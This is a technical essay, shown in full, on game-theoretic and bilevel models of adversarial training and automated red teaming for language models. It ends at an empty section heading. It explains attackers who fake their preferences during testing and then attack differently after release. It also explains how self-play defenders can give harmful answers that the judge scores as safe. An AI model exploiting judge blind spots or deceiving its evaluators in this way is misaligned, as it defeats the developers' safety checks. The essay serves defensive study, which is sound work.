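A defender may care more about how she does compared with someone who knew the adversary's payoffs. A theorem of Gan and colleagues on learning from noisy samples implies that the allowance then doubles, so her commitment guarantees her at least the robust payoff of the real game with an allowance just above 4ε. Halving ε takes about four times as many samples. The theorem also assumes that she can try any combination of defence and attack and observe both sides' payoffs, which a developer can do with an attacker she built but seldom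 with an outside one.

In the two-family example, the real adversary values a successful leak at 8 and a successful insult at 2, or 1 and 0.25 after scaling. The surrogate's payoffs are 2/3 and 1. The larger difference is for insults, so ε = 0.75 and δ would have to exceed 1.5, more than twice the gap of 2/3. Dividing the adversary's payoffs by 6 instead of 8 reduces the largest difference to 2/3, and no other scaling does better. δ would still have to exceed 4/3, so the bound does not help.

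But the robust commitment itself helps a great deal. To rule out leaks as a near-best response, the developer has to make insults better than leaks by δ for the surrogate attacker, which requires coverage of 0.4 + 0.6δ. The table shows the result.

| Allowance δ | Coverage of leaks | Harm she plans for | Harm a real adversary can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0, ties in her favour** | 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.80 |
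| **0.1** | 0.46 | 0.92 | 4.32 |
| **0.3** | 0.58 | 1.16 | 3.36 |
| **2/3 or more** | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

Once δ reaches 2/3, ruling out leaks would take so much protection away from insults that the developer does better to stop at 0.8 and accept either attack. This is her maximin strategy and also the best split against an adversary who wants to do harm. A small allowance reduces the harm only slightly. A developer who chose an allowance of 0.1 without knowing how wrong her surrogate was would expect harm of at most 0.92 but could suffer 4.32.

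#### What makes the gap small

The gap Δ shrinks as the number of attack families grows. Suppose the developer has one unit of protection for n families that are all worth 1 to the attacker. To make one family the attacker's favourite, she leaves it open and spreads her protection evenly over the others, which lowers the value of each by 1/(n − 1). With 51 families, Δ is 0.02, so the bound applies only if she knows every payoff to within 0.01. More protection would widen the gap.

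A judge that scores one kind of harm far too low also makes the gap small. In the two-family example, Δ is the lower score divided by the higher one. If the judge scored a successful leak at 0.6 instead of 4, Δ would fall from 0.67 to 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the judge badly underrates a family, which is when the developer most needs it.

Δ is negative if some attack is never the attacker's best option, whatever the defence. A leader who expects the attacker always to choose its best option can delete such an attack from the game without changing the outcome. Gan and colleagues point out that a leader who allows for near-best responses must keep the attack in the game, because an attacker who responds slightly suboptimally may still choose it.

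### When optimism and maximum caution both do worse

In the two-family example, a large allowance led to the maximin strategy, but a robust strategy can also lie between the standard and maximin strategies and beat both. Gan and colleagues show this with the following game, in which δ can be anything up to 1/2. The leader's payoff is again listed first.

| | Follower plays d | Follower plays e | Follower plays f |
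|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 1, ½ | ¼, ½ | 0, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| **Leader plays c** | ¼, ½ | ¼, ½ | ¼, ½ |

The standard strategy is a, because the follower is indifferent between d and e and the leader hopes he will choose d. If he chooses e, she gets 1/4. The maximin strategy is c, which protects her against f but never gives her more than 1/4. The robust strategy is b. Against it, the follower would lose 1/2 by playing f, which is more than the allowance, so she gets 1/2. Both alternatives are 1/4 worse. The bound of δ/Δ does not apply here because d and e are always worth the same to the follower, which makes Δ zero.

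Gan and colleagues prove that finding a robust strategy is NP-hard, even if its guaranteed payoff only has to be within 1/(2n) of the best, where n is the number of actions the follower has. No algorithm can do this efficiently for every game unless P = NP. The leader has to choose which of the follower's actions will have payoffs within δ of the follower's best, and the number of possible sets doubles with each added action. Ten families of attack give about 1,000 sets, few enough for a computer to check one by one, but 50 give about 10^15.

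The difficulty depends on the game and on how much error the leader accepts. For a fixed error, Gan and colleagues give an algorithm that is slower than polynomial time but much faster than checking every set. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. When δ is well below Δ, the mixture from the proof is a good answer and is easy to find.

### Other ways to plan for unknown payoffs

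An allowance treats every near-best response as possible, without using anything the developer knows about what attackers want. Other methods use that knowledge in different forms.

#### A probability for each type of attacker

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader assigns a probability to each type of follower and maximises her average payoff. Suppose the developer thinks that real adversaries either want what the judge rewards, with probability q, or want to do as much harm as possible. Her best choice is to cover leaks with probability 0.4, the surrogate's split, if q is above 80%, and with probability 0.8 if q is below 80%. When q is 90%, the surrogate's split gives an average harm of 1.2, compared with 1.6 for the 0.8 split, but under the surrogate's split the 10% of adversaries who want to do as much harm as possible each do 4.8.

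*Robust Bayesian Methods for Stackelberg Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, 2010) lets the attacker's payoffs follow any probability distribution. It found that standard methods, which assume the payoffs are known exactly, gave the defender poor results when the payoffs were uncertain, and that two approximate Bayesian methods did much better.

The main obstacle is assessing the distribution. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) argues that in fields such as counter-terrorism, this can be nearly as hard as assessing the payoffs. Attackers may also care about more than their average payoff. In Sinha's model of patrols in a national park, which used real data, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and this changed the best patrols. Someone who fears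 losing an account after a failed jailbreak might likewise avoid the attack with the highest average payoff.

#### A range for each payoff

Experts often find a range easier to give than a distribution. In their 2013 paper, Kiekintveld and colleagues assume that the defender knows only a lowest and a highest value for each of the attacker's payoffs. For a given coverage, let v_min(i) and v_max(i) be the least and the most that he could expect from target i. He can always get at least

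R = max_i v_min(i),

so he might attack any target with v_max(i) ≥ R. The defender chooses the coverage that gives her the best worst case over these targets.

Payoff ranges protect the developer only if they contain the true values. If she believes a successful leak is worth between 4 and 8 to an attacker and a successful insult between 2 and 6, her ranges contain both the judge's scores and the true harms, and the method has her cover leaks with probability 0.8. If she is overconfident and uses 4 to 5 for leaks and 5 to 6 for insults, she covers leaks with probability just over 0.5 and expects a harm of about 1. The real adversary values a leak at 8, which is outside her range, and does almost 4 in harm.

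Kiekintveld and colleagues' algorithm solves the problem quickly when all guards are interchangeable. It picks a payoff for the defender and checks whether she has enough protection to guarantee it. She can cover a target enough that she would still get this payoff if it were attacked, or enough that no attacker with payoffs in the ranges would choose it. For each target, the algorithm uses whichever option needs less coverage while staying consistent with the rest of the plan, then adds up the coverage. A binary search finds the highest payoff she can guarantee. The running time grows only with the square of the number of targets, and the algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time a standard solver needed for 300.

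The model includes as a special case an earlier method for attackers who choose any target whose payoff is within a fixed amount of the best available. The NP-hardness result for general games therefore does not rule out fast robust planning in simple security games.

In random games, planning for a range of attacker payoffs lowered the defender's payoff only slightly when her single estimates were correct. Kiekintveld and colleagues also converted games with payoff distributions into games with ranges. Their method beat the best Bayesian approximation when the distributions were uniform and did slightly worse when they were normal. Planning with the average payoffs did poorly in both cases. They used the range width that worked best in each setting, so a developer who had to guess the width might do less well.

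#### Regret

Preparing for the worst case can waste protection on a target where it does little good. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues propose minimising regret, the difference between what the defender gets and what she could have got if she had known the attacker's payoffs. With x for her coverage and v for his payoffs, her maximum regret is

max_v max_{x′} [ u_L(x′, v) − u_L(x, v) ],

and she chooses the x that makes this as small as possible.

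Their example has three targets and one guard. The attacker's payoffs have the same wide ranges at each target.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender's payoff if the attacked target is covered** | −6 | 5 | 3 |
| **Defender's payoff if the attacked target is uncovered** | −7 | −6 | −5 |

The maximin strategy always guards target 1, where an attack hurts the defender most, although guarding it improves her payoff there by only 1. If the attacker chooses target 2 instead, she gets −6 when she could have had 5, a regret of 11. Minimising the maximum regret means guarding the three targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22. This reduces the maximum regret to 6.2, but lowers her payoff from −6 to about −6.7 if he attacks target 1.

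With the wide ranges for leaks and insults, the developer minimises her maximum regret by covering leaks with probability 0.73. This lowers her maximum regret from 0.8 to 0.67 but raises the worst harm from 1.6 to 2.13. The table compares the methods on this example.

| Method | What she believes about attackers | Coverage of leaks | Worst harm from a real adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong Stackelberg** | They want what the judge rewards | 0.40 | 4.80 |
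| **Bayesian** | 90% want what the judge rewards, 10% want to do harm | 0.40 | 4.80 |
| **Narrow ranges** | Leak worth 4 to 5, insult 5 to 6 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| **Minimax regret** | Leak worth 4 to 8, insult 2 to 6 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| **Wide ranges** | Leak worth 4 to 8, insult 2 to 6 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

A developer can also use regret to choose which payoffs to investigate further. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues simulate asking an expert whether the attacker's payoffs at a target lie above or below the middle of their ranges, so each answer halves the ranges. Choosing each question by how much it might reduce the maximum regret worked better than asking about random targets, and the advantage was much clearer with 20 targets than with five. A developer with a few hours of a security expert's time could use the same approach and skip questions whose answers would not change her split.

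### Learning payoffs from the attacks themselves

A developer can also infer what attackers want from how they attack. This is difficult if the attackers are perfectly rational, because each attack reveals only which option was best against one defence. The number of attacks the developer must observe to find the best defence to commit to can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

Wu and colleagues, who gave the example of the follower's costly mistake, show that noisy choices make learning easier. They assume that the follower plays action j with a probability proportional to

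exp(λ u_F(x, j)),

where a larger λ means fewer mistakes. How often he chooses each action now reveals how much he values it. With λ at 7.6, an estimate from experiments on people, someone who attempts leaks twice as often as insults values them more by ln 2/7.6, or about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the leader could see the follower's exact probabilities, she would need to observe him against only as many different commitments as she has actions of her own, however many actions he has. For the developer choosing between leaks and insults, that means two different splits. When she sees only individual attacks, the number she needs for an error of ε is roughly proportional to

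m log(mn) / (ρε²),

where m and n are the numbers of actions for the leader and the follower, and ρ is typically about 1/n. This is far below the exponential worst case for perfectly rational followers.

These results assume that the defender can choose commitments in order to learn from them, and that λ stays constant. A company that releases one version of a model and watches the attacks on it has tried only one commitment. It also has no data on the attacks its monitoring misses, so its estimate of the attacker's payoffs may be worst for those attacks.

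#### Attackers who know that someone is learning from them

A follower who knows the leader is learning his payoffs can act as if they were different. The game below is based on an example from Birmpas and colleagues.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| **Leader plays b** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

The leader wants the follower to play *c* while she plays *a*. He is willing to play *c* as long as it gives him at least 0.1, so she plays *a* 90% of the time, and he gets 0.1. But suppose he acts as if *d* were worth 0.9 to him, and plays *d* whenever she plays *a* more than 10% of the time. She concludes that she can play *a* only 10% of the time. Her payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and his rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

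Birmpas and colleagues prove that in any finite game, an attacker who fakes his payoffs can lead the defender to any combination of a commitment and a response that gives her at least her maximin payoff. He can compute the fake payoffs in polynomial time. His behaviour is consistent with the fake payoffs, so checking that it fits some set of payoffs would not expose him. He gets some of these combinations only if she picks the right one of several equally good commitments. Unless her payoffs contain certain exact ties, he can avoid relying on her choice by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of his own payoff.

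The theorem assumes that the follower keeps pretending. An adversary who wants to do as much harm as possible then gains nothing by deceiving the developer in the two-family example, because her maximin strategy already limits the harm to 1.6. But he could stop pretending once she has committed. If he behaves like the surrogate attacker while she is testing, she will cover leaks with probability 0.4, and after the release he can leak data and do 4.8 units of harm. This is a particular risk with open-weight models.

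Birmpas and colleagues leave countermeasures as an open problem. In earlier work, the leader announced in advance which strategy she would use for each set of payoffs the follower might report, but the follower could report only payoffs from a finite list. Finding the best such policy seems to be very hard when he can fake any payoffs. The maximin strategy avoids this problem because it doesn't use the attacker's payoffs, so he can't influence it by faking them. The developer still needs to know how much harm each family of attacks can do.

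## Training against a diverging attacker as a bilevel problem

The developer in the two-family example set her protection by choosing a single number. To protect a real model she has to train it, which means changing millions or billions of parameters in small steps, and each step can change which attack the attacker prefers. Write θ for the parameters and x for an attack (in the two previous sections, x stood for the leader's commitment). If the attacker maximises the score S and the developer wants a low training loss L, her problem is

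min_θ L(θ, x*(θ)), where x*(θ) maximises S(θ, x).

This is a Stackelberg game written as a bilevel problem. The defender leads by choosing θ, and the attacker responds with x*(θ).

### The usual recipe and Danskin's theorem

Adversarial training usually repeats three steps:

1. Search for an attack x* that scores highly against the current parameters.
2. Hold x* fixed.
3. Change θ slightly in the direction that reduces L(θ, x*) fastest.

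The recipe takes no account of how the attacker will respond to step 3. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, justified it with Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about functions of the form φ(θ) = max_x S(θ, x). The theorem assumes that the set of allowed attacks is compact (for images, closed and bounded), that S has a gradient in θ for every attack, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and x. If only one attack x* reaches the maximum, then

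∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ S(θ, x*).

If L and S are the same function, the developer can treat the attack as fixed and still get the right gradient. A small change in θ moves the best attack slightly, but the score is flat at its peak, so this shift has almost no effect on the score, which is also the defender's loss.

Attackers seldom find the exact maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem then doesn't strictly apply, although the recipe tends to work well in practice, at least against the kind of attack used in training. Madry and colleagues argue that a step against a good but suboptimal attack still lowers the loss on that attack. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a suboptimal attack can give a gradient of zero, and training then stops even though a better attack exists.

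### The term that the recipe leaves out

When L and S differ, the attacker's response matters. The full gradient of the defender's loss is

∂L/∂θ + (dx*/dθ)ᵀ ∂L/∂x.

Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, call the two terms the explicit and the implicit gradient. The recipe uses only the explicit one. To find the other, write derivatives as subscripts and suppose that the best attack lies inside the allowed set:

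1. The score is flat at its peak, so S_x(θ, x*(θ)) = 0 for every θ.
2. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives S_xθ + S_xx (dx*/dθ) = 0.
3. If S curves downwards in every direction at the peak, S_xx has an inverse, and dx*/dθ = −S_xx⁻¹ S_xθ.
4. The missing term is therefore −S_xθᵀ S_xx⁻¹ L_x.

It vanishes if L_x is zero, so that small changes to the attack make no difference to the defender. This happens when x* maximises both L and S, even if the two functions differ. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, by Mianjy and Arora, studies such a case. The attacker maximises a mirror image of the defender's loss, and the paper proves that the attacker's search converges for two-layer networks. With two classes, both losses are highest where the classifier's margin is smallest, so an exact attacker would choose the same attack under either.

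#### A one-variable example

Let θ and x be single numbers, with

S = −(x − θ)²/2 and L = (x − 1)² + θ².

The attacker does best by copying the defender, so x*(θ) = θ. The defender's objective favors attacks near 1, which do little damage, but it also penalizes moving θ away from zero.

The recipe holds x fixed and sees only the gradient 2θ. It settles at θ = 0, where the attacker also plays 0 and the loss is 1. The missing term is 2(x − 1), because x* moves one for one with θ. Adding it gives

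2θ + 2(θ − 1) = 4θ − 2,

which is zero at θ = 0.5. The loss there is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half of what the recipe achieves.

Suppose the developer starts at this best point and applies the recipe with a step size of 0.25, which halves θ each time.

| θ before the step | Loss before the step | Loss after the step, same attack | Loss after the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
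| **0.25** | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| **0.125** | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Each training step lowers the defender's loss on the attack used in training but leaves the defender worse off once the attacker adapts. A developer who tested only on old attacks would think training was going well.

Even a correct solution to the bilevel problem can make a model less safe if the surrogate attacker's preferences differ from those of real adversaries, so the defender shouldn't always add the missing term. The solution steers the attacker towards harmless attacks in a way that depends on S. Suppose that attacks can range from 0 to 1 and that a real adversary wants to maximize L. He chooses x = 0 whatever the defender does, so the loss is 1 + θ², which is 1 for the recipe's defender and 1.25 for the bilevel defender.

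#### The BETA algorithm holds attacks fixed

BETA training, described earlier, has a bilevel formulation. But the algorithm that Robey and colleagues give for it finds an attack, computes the cross-entropy on the attacked image and takes a gradient step in θ, without accounting for how the attack would change with θ. This is standard adversarial training with a better attack. The CIFAR-10 results are evidence about that algorithm, and an exact solution of the bilevel problem might do better or worse.

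The omitted term may be small in this case. BETA can change each colour value only within a fixed range. If the best attack pushes a value firmly against its limit, a slight change in θ doesn't change that value, so only values that stop short of their limits contribute to the term.

### When several attacks are equally good

Even with L equal to S, the recipe can fail when more than one attack reaches the maximum. Madry and colleagues stated that stepping against the gradient at any best attack lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. Madry and colleagues had proved that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but where two attacks tie, the loss has a kink and can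 rise in both directions.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and attacks A and B are tied for the highest loss. The loss under A has gradient (2, 1), and the loss under B has gradient (−1, 1). With a step size of 0.1, training against A changes the parameters by (−0.2, −0.1). The loss under A falls by 0.5, but the loss under B rises by 0.1, so the worst-case loss is now 0.1 higher. A smaller step would make this increase smaller but not remove it.

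Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), combines the gradients of several attacks. In this example, adding one third of A's gradient to two thirds of B's gives (0, 1), and a step of 0.1 in the opposite direction lowers both losses by 0.1. The recipe still recovers if the attacker switches to B for the next round. After two rounds, its worst-case loss is 0.1 below the starting value, compared with 0.2 for DDi, so ties may slow training more often than they make it fail.

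Exact ties between attacks are rare, but near-ties seem common. In slides for a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, their co-author Volkan Cevher shows that searches from different starting points find clearly different attacks on the same image with similar losses. On CIFAR-10, DDi made models robust faster than the usual method early in training and was more stable. But the usual method still did better on networks with both ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are standard components, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

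### Jumps in the attacker's response

Ties do more damage when L and S differ. Let the attacker choose x between −1 and 1 to maximise S = θx. It plays 1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative. If the defender's loss is also θx, the worst case is |θ|, which has a kink at zero but no jump. *Accelerated Fully First-Order Methods for Bilevel and Minimax Optimization* (2024) gives the same attacker a defender who minimises θ² + x. Her loss is then

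θ² + 1 for θ > 0, and θ² − 1 for θ < 0.

If she starts at θ = 1, gradient descent moves her towards zero and lowers her loss from 2 to about 1. An arbitrarily small step past zero would lower it to about −1. The full gradient does not reflect this drop, because the attacker's response is constant on each side of zero and the missing term is therefore zero there. An abrupt change in the attacker's response also made the harm in the two-family example jump from 0.8 to 4.8. Chen and colleagues prove that the defender's objective is guaranteed to be continuous for every continuous loss only if the attacker's set of best responses changes continuously with θ.

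An attacker that searches locally can also jump to a different attack when its best option hasn't changed. Suppose an attack x scores 2x² − x⁴ against one defender and −x² against another. The first function has peaks at −1 and 1 with a dip between them, and the second has a single peak at zero. As training moves smoothly from one defender to the other, peaks have to merge or disappear along the way, and an attacker at a peak that disappears will move to a different attack. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of functions to show that no small adjustment of the problem can remove the points where peaks merge or disappear. Defenders at which this happens make up a negligible share of all possible defenders, but training can still pass through one.

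Jiang, Li and colleagues also argue that a leader shouldn't plan for a follower who always finds the best response, since no one can compute that response for a general non-convex problem. They replace the ideal follower with a specific algorithm, including its starting point and step size, and average the leader's loss over small random changes to the leader's decision, which smooths out jumps in the loss. This suits automated red teaming, where the developer has the attacker's code. However, the resulting defender is adapted to that search procedure, and another attacker may search differently.

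### How hard the problem can be

Running the attacker for longer doesn't always help. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (Beck, Bienstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which the leader picks two numbers, each from 1 to 10. Her best choice is (1, 10), for a payoff of 9. If the software solving the follower's problem is allowed to violate his constraints by up to 10⁻⁸, the computed solution can be (10, 10) with a payoff of 20, but her true payoff from that choice is 0. This error occurs with a follower who has only eight variables, and widening the leader's range makes it arbitrarily large.

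The follower in this game has a preference among the options that matter to the leader, but it is smaller than the tolerance. A developer faces the same problem with an attacker that is nearly indifferent between a harmless attack and a very harmful one.

*Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) shows that even when both players' objectives are perfectly smooth, the leader may have to minimise almost any function, including one with many jumps. If both objectives are polynomials, deciding whether the leader can reach a given value is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, the class one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of difficulty. Checking a proposed solution to a problem in NP is quick, but checking a proposed defence here can mean solving a hard attack problem first.

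Convexity, which makes many optimization problems easy, isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues describe a follower with a bowl-shaped objective and a leader whose resulting loss is (θ + 1)²/2. A broad class of standard algorithms stays at its starting point, θ = 0, for any number of steps fixed in advance. The follower's problem is a long chain of variables, and each step of the follower's search reaches only one more of them. The leader's loss depends on the far half of the chain, so the leader's gradient is zero until the search gets there. The follower's objective doesn't depend on θ, so the whole difficulty comes from stopping the search too early.

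Some conditions rule out these worst cases. The oldest is strong convexity, which for an attacker means that its score has a single peak and curves downwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. Chen and colleagues use the weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the attacker's gradient can be small only when its score is close to the best possible, so a search can't get stuck on a minor peak. Under this and some smoothness conditions, a simple algorithm brings the leader's gradient below ε in roughly 1/ε² steps, about as fast as ordinary gradient descent without a follower. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) studies a case between convexity and strong convexity. Attacks on neural networks are seldom guaranteed to meet any of these conditions.

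### Spam filters trained against a strategic adversary

*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) applies a bilevel model to real text. The leader trains a classifier, and the follower generates spam or fake reviews to evade it. If several responses are equally good for the follower, the leader assumes the follower will choose the one that is worst for the leader.

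The model builds on Brückner and Scheffer's *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), which already made the learner a pessimistic leader. Brückner and Scheffer argued that zero-sum models are often too pessimistic, because a fraudster's goal of profit isn't simply the reverse of an email filter's objective. They also gave the adversary a penalty for altering its data that grows with the square of the change. Together with a convex loss, this penalty gives the adversary a single best response, so the pessimistic assumption has no effect. Benfield and colleagues drop both the penalty and the convexity.

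They tested the method on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and 3,185,845 Amazon reviews from 1998 to 2014. They trained on the earliest 2,000 items from each dataset and tested on each later year separately. They represented each item only by which of the 1,000 most common words it contained. The adversary added items equal in number to 5% to 25% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set. They compared the method with ordinary logistic regression and Brückner and Scheffer's model using P₄, a score that is high only if a classifier recognises both classes well.

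| Data | Earlier years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| **Emails** | No better than logistic regression up to 2001, and generally worse | Beat Brückner and Scheffer's model every year from 2003, for at least one amount of adversarial data |
| **Reviews** | Worse than Brückner and Scheffer's model from 2004 to 2006, for every amount | Matched or beat it every year from 2007 for at least one amount, and beat it for every amount from 2012 to 2014 |

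We would expect a classifier that prepares for future changes to lose some accuracy on early data. Adding 5% or 7.5% worked best, and the largest amounts usually did worst, probably because an adversary with that much influence no longer resembles real spammers. "At least one amount" is a generous standard because it gives the new method seven chances to succeed each year. The comparison for 2012 to 2014 avoids this problem and is the best evidence for the method.

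It is less clear that the bilevel theory explains the gains. Benfield and colleagues prove that the adversary can have several best responses by giving two settings of its parameters that generate the same data. The learner's loss is the same under both, so the optimistic and pessimistic formulations give the same result for this tie.

Benfield and colleagues' algorithm also looks for a point where the learner's gradient is zero with the adversary's data held fixed, as the usual method does. The theorem behind it assumes that the adversary's loss rises at least in proportion to the distance between the adversary's parameters and the nearest best response. In the one-variable example, the loss rises only with the square of that distance, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the zero-gradient condition fails at the true solution, θ = 0.5. Benfield and colleagues use a smooth loss and put no limits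 on the adversary's parameters. Such a loss can satisfy the theorem's assumption only if it is completely flat around the best response.

The results depended heavily on where the adversary's search began. Words are either present or absent, so Benfield and colleagues replaced this step with a smooth curve so that the adversary could search using gradients. They started with a very steep curve, which is almost flat except close to the step, so the search may have had little slope to follow. The most reliable starting points copied the word frequencies of a random sample of the training data, so part of the benefit may come from adding data that resembles real messages.

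### What carries over to language models

An attack on a language model is a string of text, and there are finitely many strings up to a given length. Danskin's theorem still holds, because a finite set is compact and the model's output probabilities change smoothly with its parameters. But applying it requires finding the best attack, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. In practice, a developer can apply the theorem exactly only to a list of attacks short enough to check in full, and the guarantee covers only that list.

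Latorre and colleagues' warning about ties applies unchanged to such a list. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts DDi to language tasks by mixing the gradients of a finite set of attacks. But a list is a poor substitute for a full search when attacks vary in many ways. In *A Discretization Approach for Bilevel Optimization with Low-Dimensional and Non-Convex Lower-Level*, Jiang, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2025) replace a continuous follower's options with a grid of candidates. By their bound, halving the grid's error takes 2ᵐ times as many candidates if the options vary in m dimensions, or about 1,000 times as many for ten dimensions.

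The formula for the missing term doesn't apply to text, since text has no derivative. As θ changes, the attacker's best string stays the same for a while and then switches to another. The missing term is zero between switches, so the recipe gives the correct gradient almost everywhere, but the attacker's response happens only at the switches. If the attacker in the one-variable example can choose only multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 1, the recipe still settles at θ = 0 with a loss of 1. If ties are broken in the defender's favour, the best achievable loss is about 0.45, at θ = 0.45.

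The response becomes smooth again if the attacker chooses at random. Suppose it sends attack x with probability proportional to exp(λS(θ, x)), the model of imperfect choice from the previous section. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from its starting model has nearly this form at its optimum, with each probability also weighted by the starting model's. The gradient of the defender's average loss is then

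E[∂L/∂θ] + λ Cov(L, ∂S/∂θ),

where the average and the covariance are over the attacks that the attacker sends. The covariance term favours changes that make costly attacks score worse relative to cheap ones. A developer can estimate it from samples, without differentiating text, although she would have to keep the attacker close to its optimum as the defender changes.

In the two-family example with L as the harm and λ = 1, leaks and insults score the same at the surrogate's split, so the attacker attempts each half the time. Raising the coverage of leaks from 0.40 to 0.41 lowers the average harm by about 0.13. Of this, 0.03 is the direct effect of the new coverage, which is the only part the recipe accounts for. The other 0.10 comes from the attacker switching from leaks to insults, but a real adversary who wants to leak data would not switch.

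## What equilibrium guarantees say in attacker–defender training

Some researchers who train an attacker and a defender together argue that once training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing alone, the defender is safe on every prompt, including prompts nobody has tried. Whether this follows depends on the attacker's reward and on the kind of equilibrium.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. *MAGIC* describes a system of the same name that trains two separate models in turns. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, which trains two separate models at the same time.

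In all three systems, the attacker rewrites a plain harmful or benign request, called the seed, and the defender answers the rewritten prompt. The attacker tries to get a harmful answer when the seed is harmful and a needless refusal when it is benign.

| | Attacker's reward | Equilibrium | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-RedTeam** | The negative of the defender's, plus terms for format and for keeping the seed harmful or benign | Nash | The defender's response to every prompt scores at least zero |
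| **MAGIC** | The negative of the defender's, plus a term for format | Subgame perfect | Every response the defender might give to any prompt scores at least zero |
| **AdvGame** | The defender's goals, swapped between harmful and benign seeds | Nash, with penalties for straying from the starting models | There is exactly one equilibrium |

### Who moves first

The attacker moves first within a single exchange, and the defender moves first when a developer releases a model, but the two orders can lead to the same result. Write D for the defender's policy, the rule that gives its response to every prompt, and r(x, y) for its score when it answers prompt x with y. If nothing limits what D can learn, then

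max_D min_x r(x, D(x)) = min_x max_y r(x, y).

The defender can commit to a policy before the attacker picks the worst prompt for it, or the attacker can pick a prompt first and the defender can then find the best answer. The defender does equally well either way, because the best policy gives the best answer to each prompt. But a defender with limited capacity can't perfect every answer separately, and may do worse when it has to commit first.

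### The Self-RedTeam proof

In Self-RedTeam, a judge model decides whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains points for a harmless response and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains or loses points depending on whether it refused when it should have. MAGIC scores the defender in almost the same way, with a weight of 1 for harm and 0.5 for refusal. The defender gets the following scores, and the attacker gets the negative of each.

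| | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Harmless answer** | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Harmful answer** | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 uses a simpler scale, on which an unsafe response scores −1, a refusal scores 0 and other safe responses score between 0 and 1. Write V(A, D) for the defender's average score when attacker A plays against defender D. The theorem says that if (A\*, D\*) is a Nash equilibrium, D\* responds safely to every prompt. The proof is by contradiction:

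1. Suppose D\* gives an unsafe response to some prompt x₀. An attacker that always sent x₀ would hold the defender to a score of −1.
2. At an equilibrium, A\* does at least as well for itself as that attacker would. Its payoff is the negative of the defender's, so V(A\*, D\*) ≤ −1.
3. A defender that refuses every request scores at least 0 against any attacker, including A\*.
4. D\* would therefore gain by switching to constant refusal, so (A\*, D\*) was not an equilibrium.

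One of the proof's four premises is that the judge's score is the payoff. "Unsafe" in step 1 therefore means that the judge scored the response −1. The theorem limits the judge's score but not the true harm H, so D\* may give any number of harmful responses that the judge mistakes for safe ones.

Step 3 requires that a refusal never score below zero. This holds in the table above, but it would fail if refusal were weighted more heavily than harm. With weights of 1 for harm and 1.5 for refusal, refusing a benign request would score −0.5 and answering it harmfully would score 0.5, so a score above zero would no longer mean that the response was safe.

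Step 2 needs the two payoffs to be exactly opposed. This premise fails if the attacker maximises some other score.

The proof also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't guarantee this, and simple training methods can fail to reach one even in a zero-sum game. Suppose the attacker chooses a number a to raise the product a × d, while the defender chooses d to lower it. The equilibrium is at a = d = 0. If both follow their gradients simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, a becomes a + 0.1d and d becomes d − 0.1a. The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% with every step, so after 100 steps the players are 64% further away than when they started.

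*GARIP*, a paper on self-play in zero-sum games, describes the usual remedy, which is to pull each player towards a reference strategy. If the reference is fixed, the players reach the equilibrium of a modified game that includes the pull. Self-RedTeam has a weak pull towards the starting model, so even if it converges, the defender might keep an unsafe response because removing it would take the model too far from where it began.

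### One model in two roles

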